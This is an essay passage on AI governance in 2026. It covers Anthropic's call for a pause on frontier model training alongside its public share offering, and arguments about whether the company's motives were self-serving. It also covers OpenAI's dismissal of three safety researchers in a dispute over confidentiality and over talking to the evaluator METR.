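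In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects more to Amodei's role than to his rules. He questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic called for a pause in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). In November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, and 11 days later it announced its training delay.

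A rule that slows every company can benefit the leader by helping to preserve its lead. But a waiting period would hurt Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it would have to set aside the most capable model for research. The charge of self-interest is therefore stronger against expensive audits than against a waiting period. Anthropic could also have a selfish reason to want a rule that would make everyone safer, so the rule cannot be judged by the company's motives.

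### The dismissals at OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were supporting a letter their employers had endorsed. Raising a specific concern outside the company can be much riskier. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

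OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job.

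Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, since leaked details could help a rival or a criminal. But rules against leaks also let the company decide which evidence of danger an evaluator sees. California's law protects reports to officials and managers, and METR is neither, so the law may not cover conversations like Korbak's.

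Even if OpenAI was right about the rules, the dismissals may have made other employees more cautious. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about their case had discouraged open disagreement about safety. VandeHei and Allen reported that in late November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Outsiders would need the kind of detail that confidentiality rules cover to judge whether those employees are right.
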